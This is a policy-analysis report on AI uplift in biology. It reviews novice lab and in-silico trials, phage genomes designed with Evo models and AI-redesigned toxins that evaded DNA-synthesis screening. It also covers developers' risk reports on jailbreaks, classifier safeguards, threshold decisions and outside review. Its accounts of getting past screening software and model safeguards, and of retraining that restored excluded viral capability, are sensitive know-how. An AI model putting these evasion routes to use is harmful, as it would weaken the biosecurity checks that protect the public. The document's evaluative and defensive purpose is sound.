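This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it assumes that a model's help carries over from one laboratory task to another. The calculation lets results on each task influence the estimates for the others, so the good result for growing cells raises the estimate for joining DNA, where the model group did slightly worse. For the core sequence, it turns an observed ratio of 0.79 into an estimate of 1.32. The chat records suggest that the models were good at some tasks and bad at others, which would make the assumption much less reasonable. Participants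 got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for joining DNA the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What a null result can show

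A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power. They expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish the core sequence, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected.

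The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. If the model doubles a base rate of 6.6 per cent, p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. The term in square brackets is then about 0.176, the squared difference is about 0.0044, and n is roughly 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

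The formula assumes a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. Hong and colleagues chose a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and would need about 250 per group. The number needed depends heavily on the base rate and the size of the effect, as the same two-sided formula shows:

| Success rate without a model | Model multiplies it by 1.4 | Model doubles it | Model triples it |
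|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 1,640 per group | 320 per group | 100 per group |
| 20% | 440 per group | 80 per group | 20 per group |

If the true effect on the core sequence were a ratio of 1.4, a trial would need well over 3,000 people to detect it reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its main result does not show that models had no effect.

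By a standard calculation, four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true overall success rate of between 2 and 13 per cent, so most novices like these would fail with mid-2025 models and eight weeks. This is reassuring for a legislator worried that chatbots had already made virus production easy for anyone. But the number of novices who can succeed may have doubled, even if 95 per cent still fail.

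Choosing a better task would help more than recruiting thousands of people. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because most of their control group eventually finished the one they used. The larger trial's core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone in either group completed it. An ideal task would be nearly impossible with the internet alone but feasible with good advice, and researchers can find one only through expensive pilot work. Counting the intermediate steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, is a cheaper way to get more information, although finishing half the steps is weaker evidence of danger than finishing them all.

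### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reported a much more alarming result. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI access could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

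According to the paper, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was just over 17 per cent with models and about 5 per cent with only the internet, which is still a large gain, at about three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts averaged 22.2 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices averaged 10.4 per cent without models and 41.3 per cent with them, while experts averaged 31 per cent. Novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts only 15 to 30, which weakens the claim that AI lifted novices above experts. Novices with and without models had the same time limits, so this problem does not affect the comparison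 between them.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds supplied all the answers on six of the eight task sets, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. Alternating is a sensible way to control for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were assigned at random and mostly did one coding task each.

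Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They base this on those participants' written comments, which gave no sign of such difficulty. A participant who ran into a refusal but didn't mention it would therefore be counted as having had little difficulty.

### Why the results differ

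Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from their different units. The laboratory estimate of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, while the computer-based study's estimate of 4.16 is in a different unit and converts to a ratio of about 3.5. The conversion also lowers the bottom of that study's interval from 2.63 to about 2.4, so it slightly overlaps the laboratory interval, which ends at 2.62. A real difference between the two results almost certainly remains.

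Participants in both studies used much the same systems from mid-2025, so the age of the models does not explain the difference between the two studies. It may explain some of the contrast with the RAND and OpenAI studies, whose models were about two years older.

The most obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, which novices need in a laboratory but not to answer a written question. The step-by-step results fit this explanation, because models helped more people start and make progress without clearly helping more of them finish. But manual skill can't explain all the results. The model group did best at growing cells, even though that depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. The models' mistakes held people back in joining DNA, which involves a lot of sequence analysis on a computer.

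The scoring method probably matters as much. In the main laboratory result, a participant who grew the cells and joined the DNA but failed to make the virus counts the same as one who quit in the first week. The computer-based study gave credit for each question separately, so a little help from a model on many questions could show up in the results.

The control group also had much more time to catch up in the laboratory. In eight weeks, a person with only the internet can watch videos, make mistakes and try again. If the trial had stopped earlier, the model group's six-day lead in growing cells might have produced a bigger gap in success. Saving a few days may not matter much to an attacker with months to spare. However, in the computer-based study, the control group's scores barely changed as participants spent more time working.

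Participants in both studies probably got less out of the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model working alone beat novices using models on most of the task sets where a comparison was possible. In one case the model scored 49.2 per cent and the novices 25.3 per cent, so people must have been rejecting or spoiling good answers. In the laboratory study, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which suggests that using models more is not enough. If people learn to use models well, the benefit could grow even if the models don't improve.

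One exception in the computer-based study was a long virology task, on which novices averaged 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them. The researchers had given everyone a published paper on the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for it. Much of the models' help on other tasks may therefore have come from finding such information. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

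The planning study by Gupta and colleagues also doesn't fit a simple contrast between laboratory and computer work, because it took place entirely on computers and found no material uplift in biology. Models seem to help novices most with self-contained problems that have a right answer. The evidence that they help with long projects, whether on paper or in the laboratory, is much weaker.

The two estimates measure different things, so policymakers should not average them. The computer-based study is good evidence that models give novices knowledge they would otherwise struggle to find. The laboratory trial shows that in 2025 this knowledge was rarely enough for novices to make a finished product.

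### The delay between a trial and the models on sale

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out six months later. As new models came out during the trial, participants got access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, so the results reflect a changing mixture of models. The Los Alamos pilot appeared a year after OpenAI released the full version of o1.

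Null results become outdated faster than positive ones. If an old model helped novices, a newer and more capable one probably will too, but successors to a model that failed to help might still do so. The 2025 laboratory trial therefore gives governments little basis for judging models released in late 2026.

Reflection AI's report on Beam describes one small trial with models from 2026. Ten people wrote plans with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and the median score in both groups was zero. This comparison can help a developer judge whether releasing its model would add to what anyone can already download. It cannot show whether either model helps people more than the internet alone, because both groups used AI. The test may also be too hard to reveal a difference, since at least half of each group scored zero.

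### Safe tasks, ethics and cost

Hong and colleagues chose a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that the products of one task could not be used in the next to create a hazard. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that tasks must be safe even when participants make mistakes, since novices will make many.

These precautions make a trial less realistic, so its results can either overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants in the eight-week trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. Passing every task therefore did not show that someone could complete the whole project alone. But a real attacker would have more time and could ask for help and study at home, which the trial did not allow.

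Ethics boards approved both laboratory studies, and participants gave written consent. The eight-week trial also had an advisory board that weighed the risks of publishing its results. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their analysis before learning who was in which group, so there is little reason to suspect the result. A regulator that wanted to rely on such a trial would still be wise to fund it itself.

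Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, not including the time of the staff who prepared materials, supervised safety and tested samples. With 320 people per group, the same design would take about 100,000 participant hours. Paper exercises don't need a laboratory, but experts have to grade them. Gupta and colleagues had at least four experts grade each plan, and invited more than 7,000 people to find their 527 participants.

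Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run such a trial for every new model. They suggest that several organisations pool their resources for one or more large trials, identify the specific points where a model helps, and turn those into cheap tests for later models. This is the most practical proposal so far, because it would tie benchmark scores to what people did in a trial. The link would weaken as models and their users change, so someone would still have to repeat the expensive trial periodically.

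## Computational and laboratory tests of biological AI models

Chatbot benchmarks and trials with volunteers both depend on someone being able to recognize a successful result. A biological AI model, however, may produce a string of letters that stands for a protein or a stretch of DNA, and even an expert often cannot tell by reading it whether the molecule would work. Other software can predict what the molecule would do, but only a laboratory test can confirm the prediction.

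### Why tests for chatbots do not transfer

Refusal rates provide very little information about the risks of these models. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* proposes a safety test for protein-design tools that sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and malicious ones. In a pilot, RFdiffusion, which designs new protein structures, refused no requests, and its designs got similar plausibility scores regardless of how hazardous the request was. Refusals can mislead even when a language model writes the protein sequence. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its sequences were.

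A model could score well on some accuracy tests without having learned any useful biology. Chan and colleagues warn that when a test asks a model to classify sequences or predict their properties, simple statistical features, such as a sequence's length, can be enough to solve it. They want evaluators to check whether the model still scores well after controlling for those features.

Even a sound score measures only one kind of ability. Predicting a protein's shape, designing a new protein, writing a whole genome and producing a living organism with hazardous traits are separate achievements, and success at one does not imply success at the next. A new sequence is also not necessarily dangerous. To cause a large outbreak, a virus would need several other traits, such as the ability to spread between hosts and withstand their immune defences.

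Evaluators who suspect that a model can design a more dangerous pathogen cannot responsibly build the pathogen to check, even though that may be the most informative test. They can stop at computer predictions, or build something harmless and judge how far the result applies to dangerous pathogens. Two prominent studies from 2025 took these two approaches.

### Phage genomes designed by AI

Researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute wanted to know whether AI could design a complete, working genome. They chose bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and used a very well-studied phage with only 11 genes as their template. Scientists sequenced its whole genome in 1977 and built it from synthetic DNA in 2003, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025).

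The team released the study as a preprint in September 2025, and the journal Science published it on 6 August 2026. The models, Evo and Evo 2, generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the researchers selected nearly 300. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of these and that 16 produced working phages. That is a success rate of 5.6 per cent.

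Even this figure may flatter the models. Simon Jackson, a phage researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, points out that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution improved the designs. Only about eight of the 285 both worked and still matched what the models had written. (Some of the others might have worked without the mutations.)

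The working phages were good at killing bacteria. Some beat the natural phage in direct competition, and mixtures of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it.

The researchers limited the danger in several ways. They used harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*, and the 16 phages grew only on the intended strain and a close relative, not on six others. The models' developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. These precautions were largely voluntary, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*

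The study is strong evidence that AI can help write a small viral genome, because the researchers made the phages and watched them kill bacteria. It is much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, partly because the template was small and familiar. Researchers can also see within hours whether a phage works in a dish, but no equally quick or safe test would show whether a new virus could spread among people. Chan and colleagues had found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked.

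The study revealed no flaw that anyone could fix, so the responses were mostly recommendations. In a commentary in the same journal, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University argued that scientists can now compose viral genomes with AI, but without the governance needed to steer this ability. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports that they said nobody should use such data to generate genomes for pathogens of humans, animals or plants. They also called for a legal requirement to screen synthetic DNA orders.

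### Redesigned proteins and screening software

The other study tested the software that DNA synthesis companies use for that screening, which compares each order with known hazardous sequences. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the company's Eric Horvitz began to worry in late 2023 that AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its function but no longer resembled the original closely enough for the software to detect it.

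Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on computers and ran them through four screening systems. The systems caught the variants inconsistently and missed thousands.

The researchers told the companies about the weakness before publishing, and the companies updated their software. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. The 3 per cent they missed is a share of those sequences, not of all 75,000 variants, so it doesn't show how many orders would be missed. An attacker would also need the missed variant to work.

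Nobody knew whether any of the variants would work, because the team made none of the proteins. That decision was the study's main safety limit and its main weakness as evidence. The gap in the software was serious if most redesigned toxins keep their function, but if most lose it, many of the molecules the software missed were harmless. The original study shows only that the software could miss sequences that a computer predicted would work.

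Some of the same researchers later took up this question with staff from the US standards institute NIST. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. This is a practical compromise for official assessors too, but it requires evidence that the stand-ins behave enough like the dangerous proteins.

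The details of the original study were hazardous. The journal Science rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Horvitz then funded a non-profit to decide how much to share with each person who asked. It was the first time the journal had used tiered access. A government that publishes assessments of biological AI models will face the same problem, since the details others need to check a report may also make it possible to misuse.

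Wittmann and colleagues expect better design tools to require better screening, so the repair will not last indefinitely and the testing has to be repeated. The screening software also searches for altered versions of known hazards. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous is a significant further challenge.

In tests reported in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025), current predictive filters could not reliably flag even known threats. The paper draws a more radical conclusion, arguing for a shift of effort towards rapid laboratory testing and flexible manufacturing of medical supplies, so that governments can respond to whatever gets through. Governments need that capacity anyway, because outbreaks also occur naturally. But the 2025 repair is a good reason to keep the filters, since a software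 update closed most of a known gap at far lower cost than a vaccine campaign against an outbreak.

### A list of capabilities of concern

Laboratory studies like these take months, and nobody can run one for every biological AI model, so assessors need a way to choose which models to test. The leading proposal is a list of "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that would trigger closer review.

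The idea came from a National Academies workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing computational studies of biological agents. Pannu told Congress that the workshop highlighted the need for an authoritative working group to set up tiered oversight, and for a list modelled on the categories of "dual-use research of concern". The US government uses those categories to identify legitimate experiments that others could easily misuse. Pannu's team and other groups have since started defining the capabilities, but she says the field has no comprehensive shared understanding of which ones matter or how to test for them.

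The minimum given on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page would cover models that make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new variants or new biological constructs that could start a pandemic. It includes pandemics among animals and plants, which a health department's list might leave out.

Under tiered review, most developers would have little to do. A team modeling how plant enzymes fold could continue and publish openly, since nothing on the list would apply. A team whose model might design working viruses would need a further risk assessment. Pannu wants CAISI to develop evaluations for use before a model is built and before it is released.

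The list would define models by what they can do. This makes more sense than relying on what their developers intend, because a test of intended use would let through models that might also be misused. Pannu points out that a model that designs a harmless viral shell to deliver gene therapy might also help someone design a virus that evades vaccines.

A workable list of AI abilities would need a reliability threshold for each one. The Evo models can design working phages (viruses that infect bacteria), but only about one in 18 designs succeeded. An entry for "designs working viral genomes" would not distinguish them from a model that succeeded nine times in ten. The list would also need to separate phages from viruses that infect people. Otherwise, promising research on antibiotic-resistant infections would face the same restrictions as work on pandemic pathogens.

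Reviewing a model before it is built is even harder, because nobody can yet reliably predict what it will be able to do. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers do not know how training data translate into capability. A model might need data on a particular virus to reproduce it, or data on related viruses might be enough. She also said that nobody knows how quickly early signs of viral design ability would lead to full ability. Early review could still help people agree on which tests to run later, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

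### How many tools there are, and how open

The index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified the 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries mentioned earlier, which gives some idea of the workload. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The index assesses a selection of 57 state-of-the-art tools in detail and compares their potential for misuse with how easily people could obtain them. Of these tools, 47 (82.5 per cent) had at least one open-source component. Among the tools rated potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. That percentage could be based on as few as 13 tools (8 of 13), in which case rating one tool differently could change it by several percentage points.

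The index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, which suggests that developers were not generally restricting access more for riskier tools. But with only 57 tools, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would not be statistically significant, so the index could have missed a modest tendency towards caution.

Still, the index makes tiered review look feasible. If only a small fraction of a thousand tools need a close look, a small office could review them. It would have to repeat the sorting often, because a list of the best tools from 2024 is of little use for judging those that appeared two years later.

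### Release without checks, and the case for openness

Pannu told Congress that developers are releasing more capable biological models, often without basic safety assessments, which would be unacceptable in other areas of life-science research. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that researches safeguards for biotechnology, told Scientific American that many developers care about releasing models responsibly, but that they are not required to and often lack official guidance.

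In 2024 an international group of developers signed a voluntary statement of commitments that included safety evaluations, and more than 150 signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for biosecurity risks. NTI has built a tool that checks what users ask a protein-design model to target, judging the target by its function and not just its sequence. A company that hosts such a model could use the tool, but someone running a private copy could easily leave it out.

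Sceptics reply that the models are still too unreliable to justify much alarm. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre's Spanish partner that he considers the risk lower than that of ordinary language models, because researchers have to test designed genomes one by one and most fail. He doubts that better versions will bring a qualitative leap, because data are limited. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that sequences from Evo 2 fail to preserve some features of natural genomes, including their long-range organisation.

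Restrictions would also have drawbacks. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that openness can speed up discovery and widen access to powerful tools. Evo 2's developers released the code and technical information, and other laboratories now use their models routinely. A permission system would probably hurt researchers outside a few wealthy institutions the most. Tessa Alexanian, who works on biosecurity standards and helped run the screening study, told Scientific American that policymakers worry that overregulation could hold back useful research.

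The sceptics are probably right about current models. A success rate of 5 per cent with a familiar phage is far from designing a pandemic virus, and anyone who tried would still need a laboratory and considerable skill. But this supports releasing current models more than it supports leaving future ones unchecked. Developers cannot recall a model once they release it openly, so its reliability should be tested before release. A basic assessment need not lead to restrictions, and for most models it would cost little compared with training.

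### Controlling data instead of models

Another approach is to restrict the data from which a model could learn dangerous abilities. This could remove the need to assess each model separately, since one decision about a dataset would affect every model that might train on it.

Pannu and her colleagues have proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, modeled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Controls become stricter as the risk grows relative to the benefit. The highest levels would cover a narrow category of new data about how genetic changes affect a pathogen's traits, such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Approved researchers could still work with this data inside secure computing environments. Hospitals and statistical agencies already control access to health and financial records similarly. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference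 on biotechnology endorsed targeted controls on biological data.

Limits on data have an advantage over testing because they can work before anyone has built a model. They are also easier to explain to scientists, who may accept limits on one dataset more readily than a review of an entire project. Some developers already exclude data on viruses, but Pannu notes that no government-backed expert panel has told them which data matter.

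There is some evidence that excluding viral data from training works. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2's developers found the model performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The Arc Institute's claim that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" because of the exclusions is too strong as a lasting guarantee. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers partly reversed the exclusion in Evo 2 with further training, though the ability they restored was modest. Inglesby and Hanke, quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, call the safeguard commendable but treat its durability as an open question.

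Controls can do little about data that are already public, because people will have copies. They are most useful for unpublished experiments, and a government that funds such experiments can set conditions before the work starts. Officials would also have to avoid restricting data that vaccine developers need, which is easier if the top levels stay narrow.

Data controls cannot fully replace tests of models. Deciding which datasets to protect requires measuring how much they affect a model's capabilities, for instance by comparing models trained with and without them on a harmless proxy task. Assessors would also need to test important models after release, in case further training had restored capabilities that the developers left out by excluding data.

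### Models that fall outside the law

Most current laws would not require any of these tests for a biological AI model. California and the European Union identify the models they regulate mainly by computing power and general use, and Evo 2 falls outside both laws. Smaller tools are even further below the computing thresholds. By the usual estimate, training a protein model with one billion parameters on 500 billion letters of sequence would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is 0.003 per cent of California's threshold and 3 per cent of the lower threshold that President Biden's order set for models trained on biological sequences.

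Lower computing thresholds would cover more models, but not necessarily the dangerous ones. A large model of plant genomes may use far more computing than a small model trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Further training can also add or restore an ability with relatively little computing, so it may barely change the operation count on which a law relies.

Revenue is an even worse guide to risk, because universities and non-profits such as the Arc Institute build many of the leading biological models and give them away. California reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That makes sense if the aim is to spare start-ups, but it also exempts developers that have no sales and can still release a capable tool worldwide.

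Laws on general-purpose models indirectly cover some of the risk from biological AI models. RAND has designed tests of whether language-model agents can choose a suitable biological tool for a task, navigate its code and carry out basic operations. A developer covered by California's or Europe's law could run similar tests before release to assess what its model adds when connected to a biological tool. This would help address the concern that agents let non-experts use specialist software, but it would not cover experts who use the tool directly.

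A legislature that wants to cover biological AI models should name them explicitly and use capabilities of concern to decide which need a full assessment. Computing power could remain one warning sign, alongside training on sensitive pathogen data or a stated ability to design viruses. The November 2026 screening policy would still matter for designs from models that these criteria miss, but it applies only when someone orders the DNA.

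## Developers' risk reports, outside reviews and records of misuse

Few laws apply to the makers of biological AI models, but the companies that make the leading chatbots publish their own risk assessments. These companies have evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as test results from models with the safeguards switched off, logs of what users asked, and details of their own security failures.

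These documents are best read like medical case reports, as evidence that something can happen but not of how often it does. A report on one patient can establish that a drug can cause a side effect, but not how common the side effect is, because the author chose which patient to describe.

### From test results to a judgement of risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is a useful example because it sets out each step of the company's argument. It covers all of Anthropic's models together and treats known and novel weapons separately.

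Anthropic's threat model for known weapons begins with an individual or small group with modest resources who wants to commit mass murder. The company prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It cites Righetti's risk model on likelihood and adds that the methods for such estimates remain very uncertain.

Anthropic's most important assumption is that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers along the way. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that work on every question and keep the answers good. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the answers worse, would be of little use to such a person. Anthropic admits that it can't be confident in the assumption, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry on alone.

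The capability evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's strongest model at the time, came from several models:

| Evidence | Result | Model tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day trial of planning on paper | 63% | Claude Opus 4 | 25% with the internet only |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | More risk at some stages, but critical errors remained | Claude Opus 4 | None |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.89 and 0.91 | Claude Sonnet 4.5; Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's cut-off of 0.8 |
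| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.1% for experts |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Above the human baseline on all four | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human baseline |

Both exercises in which people worked with the model used Claude Opus 4, which was nine months old by then. Anthropic says it saves these expensive exercises for weaker models, where the result could decide which safeguards apply, because any model as capable as Opus 4 gets the stronger safeguards anyway. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it leaves legislators without a measure of how much the newest model helps people.

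Outsiders also struggle to interpret the results that Anthropic does publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the biological tests in developers' model cards and found that it could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because benchmarks usually come with example questions. For other kinds of test, the companies published too little to show what a score meant. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

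Anthropic does not claim to know how dangerous its models would be without safeguards, because it is unsure who the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests use safe stand-ins for the real tasks. Anthropic therefore focuses its argument on the safeguards, mainly a set of classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous material. It also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that works across the whole subject, looks for jailbreaks for sale online, and protects the model's weights against theft.

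The company had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February, it knew of none that had been available in at least the previous six months. But fixing the jailbreaks that its paid testers found privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

Some customers use the models without the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other people had exemptions, and US government users with security clearances could work without the classifiers on secret networks. Anthropic vets the commercial customers by hand and considers it unlikely, though not implausible, that an attacker would gain access this way.

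Anthropic concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons is "very low but not negligible". It thinks the same would be true of the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. It gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand each year or one in a million. Because Anthropic concedes that the models may be capable enough to help, its conclusion depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

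For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic relied mainly on its judgement that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and listed only continued monitoring of capabilities as a safeguard. Automated tests gave that judgement little support. On questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, the model scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with doctorates. The reassuring evidence came from experts who used the model. When PhD-level experts used it to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their plans contained 5.6 critical failures on average, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic needed to rule out serious help. Specialists who questioned the model found it fast at summarising papers and producing ideas, but bad at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

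Anthropic rated this risk "low", with "substantial uncertainty", and acknowledged that it had not yet worked out detailed threat models for novel weapons. Its argument was therefore least developed for the attacks it thought could do the most damage.

### Thresholds reached and thresholds not ruled out

A developer can conclude that a model is below a capability threshold, that it is above it, or that the tests are inconclusive. In the first prominent decisions, developers found the tests inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic said this was a precaution because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

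The planning trial illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic had set a cut-off at 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70 per cent. The group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, a range of about 2 to 3 times the control score that includes the cut-off. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with the weaker safeguards, scored 42 per cent, plus or minus 11 points, and even the top of that range is well below the cut-off.

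OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other software for its user. The company treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic's position on its lower threshold, CB-1, hardened during 2026.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
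|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower threshold | Could not be ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CB-1 | Potentially met, with high uncertainty |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CB-2 | Not met |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Likely crossed |
| Second half of 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Treated as met |
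| Second half of 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Not met |

*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Mythos Preview, reports that the model could save even experts substantial time, but that Anthropic still put the catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible". The two findings are consistent because the risk rating also takes the safeguards into account.

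Finding that a model has reached a threshold and failing to rule it out can trigger the same safeguards, but they are different as evidence. Failing to rule it out partly reflects the quality of the tests as well as the model's capability, and a company with poor tests would have to report it more often. In the 2025 announcements, both companies decided to apply safeguards because they could not show that the model was below the threshold, so the announcements should not be counted as two discoveries of dangerous capability.

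A finding of "not reached" also needs careful reading, because Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 during 2026. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups to make novel weapons. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's next risk report, published on 14 August. Anthropic said in August that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old threshold if it were read literally.

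The old wording may have been too broad, as Anthropic had suggested. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all other routes. He would also set a much higher bar for loosening a threshold while a decision is pending, since such a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance. A regulator could deal with this by requiring the company to report each model against both the old and new wording for about a year.

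### What outside reviewers could check

An outside group published a critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision using only the evidence that Anthropic had made public. The group accepted the decision's main conclusion, that the model probably did not meet CB-2, but objected that too little evidence supported it. Much of the case rested on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons.

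The critics also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. In a task on designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of software tools and an allowance of one million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). The critics priced that allowance at about $50 and estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times more resources. This comparison is rough because a scientist's time and a model's tokens are different kinds of resources. The critics proposed rerunning the test with larger allowances and publishing how the score changes, which would cost little.

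The critics' strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside access to Mythos 5.1 for testing chemical and biological weapons risks, though it had given outside testers a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. They wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data, ask the company follow-up questions and then publish its own conclusions. They cited SecureBio's review of an earlier risk report as a precedent.

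SecureBio reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's February report. In the public version, Anthropic withheld one of the report's eight variants of the threat, a section on safeguards, an appendix and some shorter passages, so only a reviewer with the full text can check whether those parts support the conclusion.

However, SecureBio also helped to develop the Virology Capabilities Test and the long virology tasks, supplied the questions on creative biology, and advised Anthropic on the threat model. Few organisations know enough to do such a review, so some overlap between contributors and reviewers is hard to avoid, and a reviewer that built a test will know its faults. But a reviewer that helped to draw up a threat model is badly placed to notice what it omits. A government could pair such a reviewer with one that has no earlier connection to the company.

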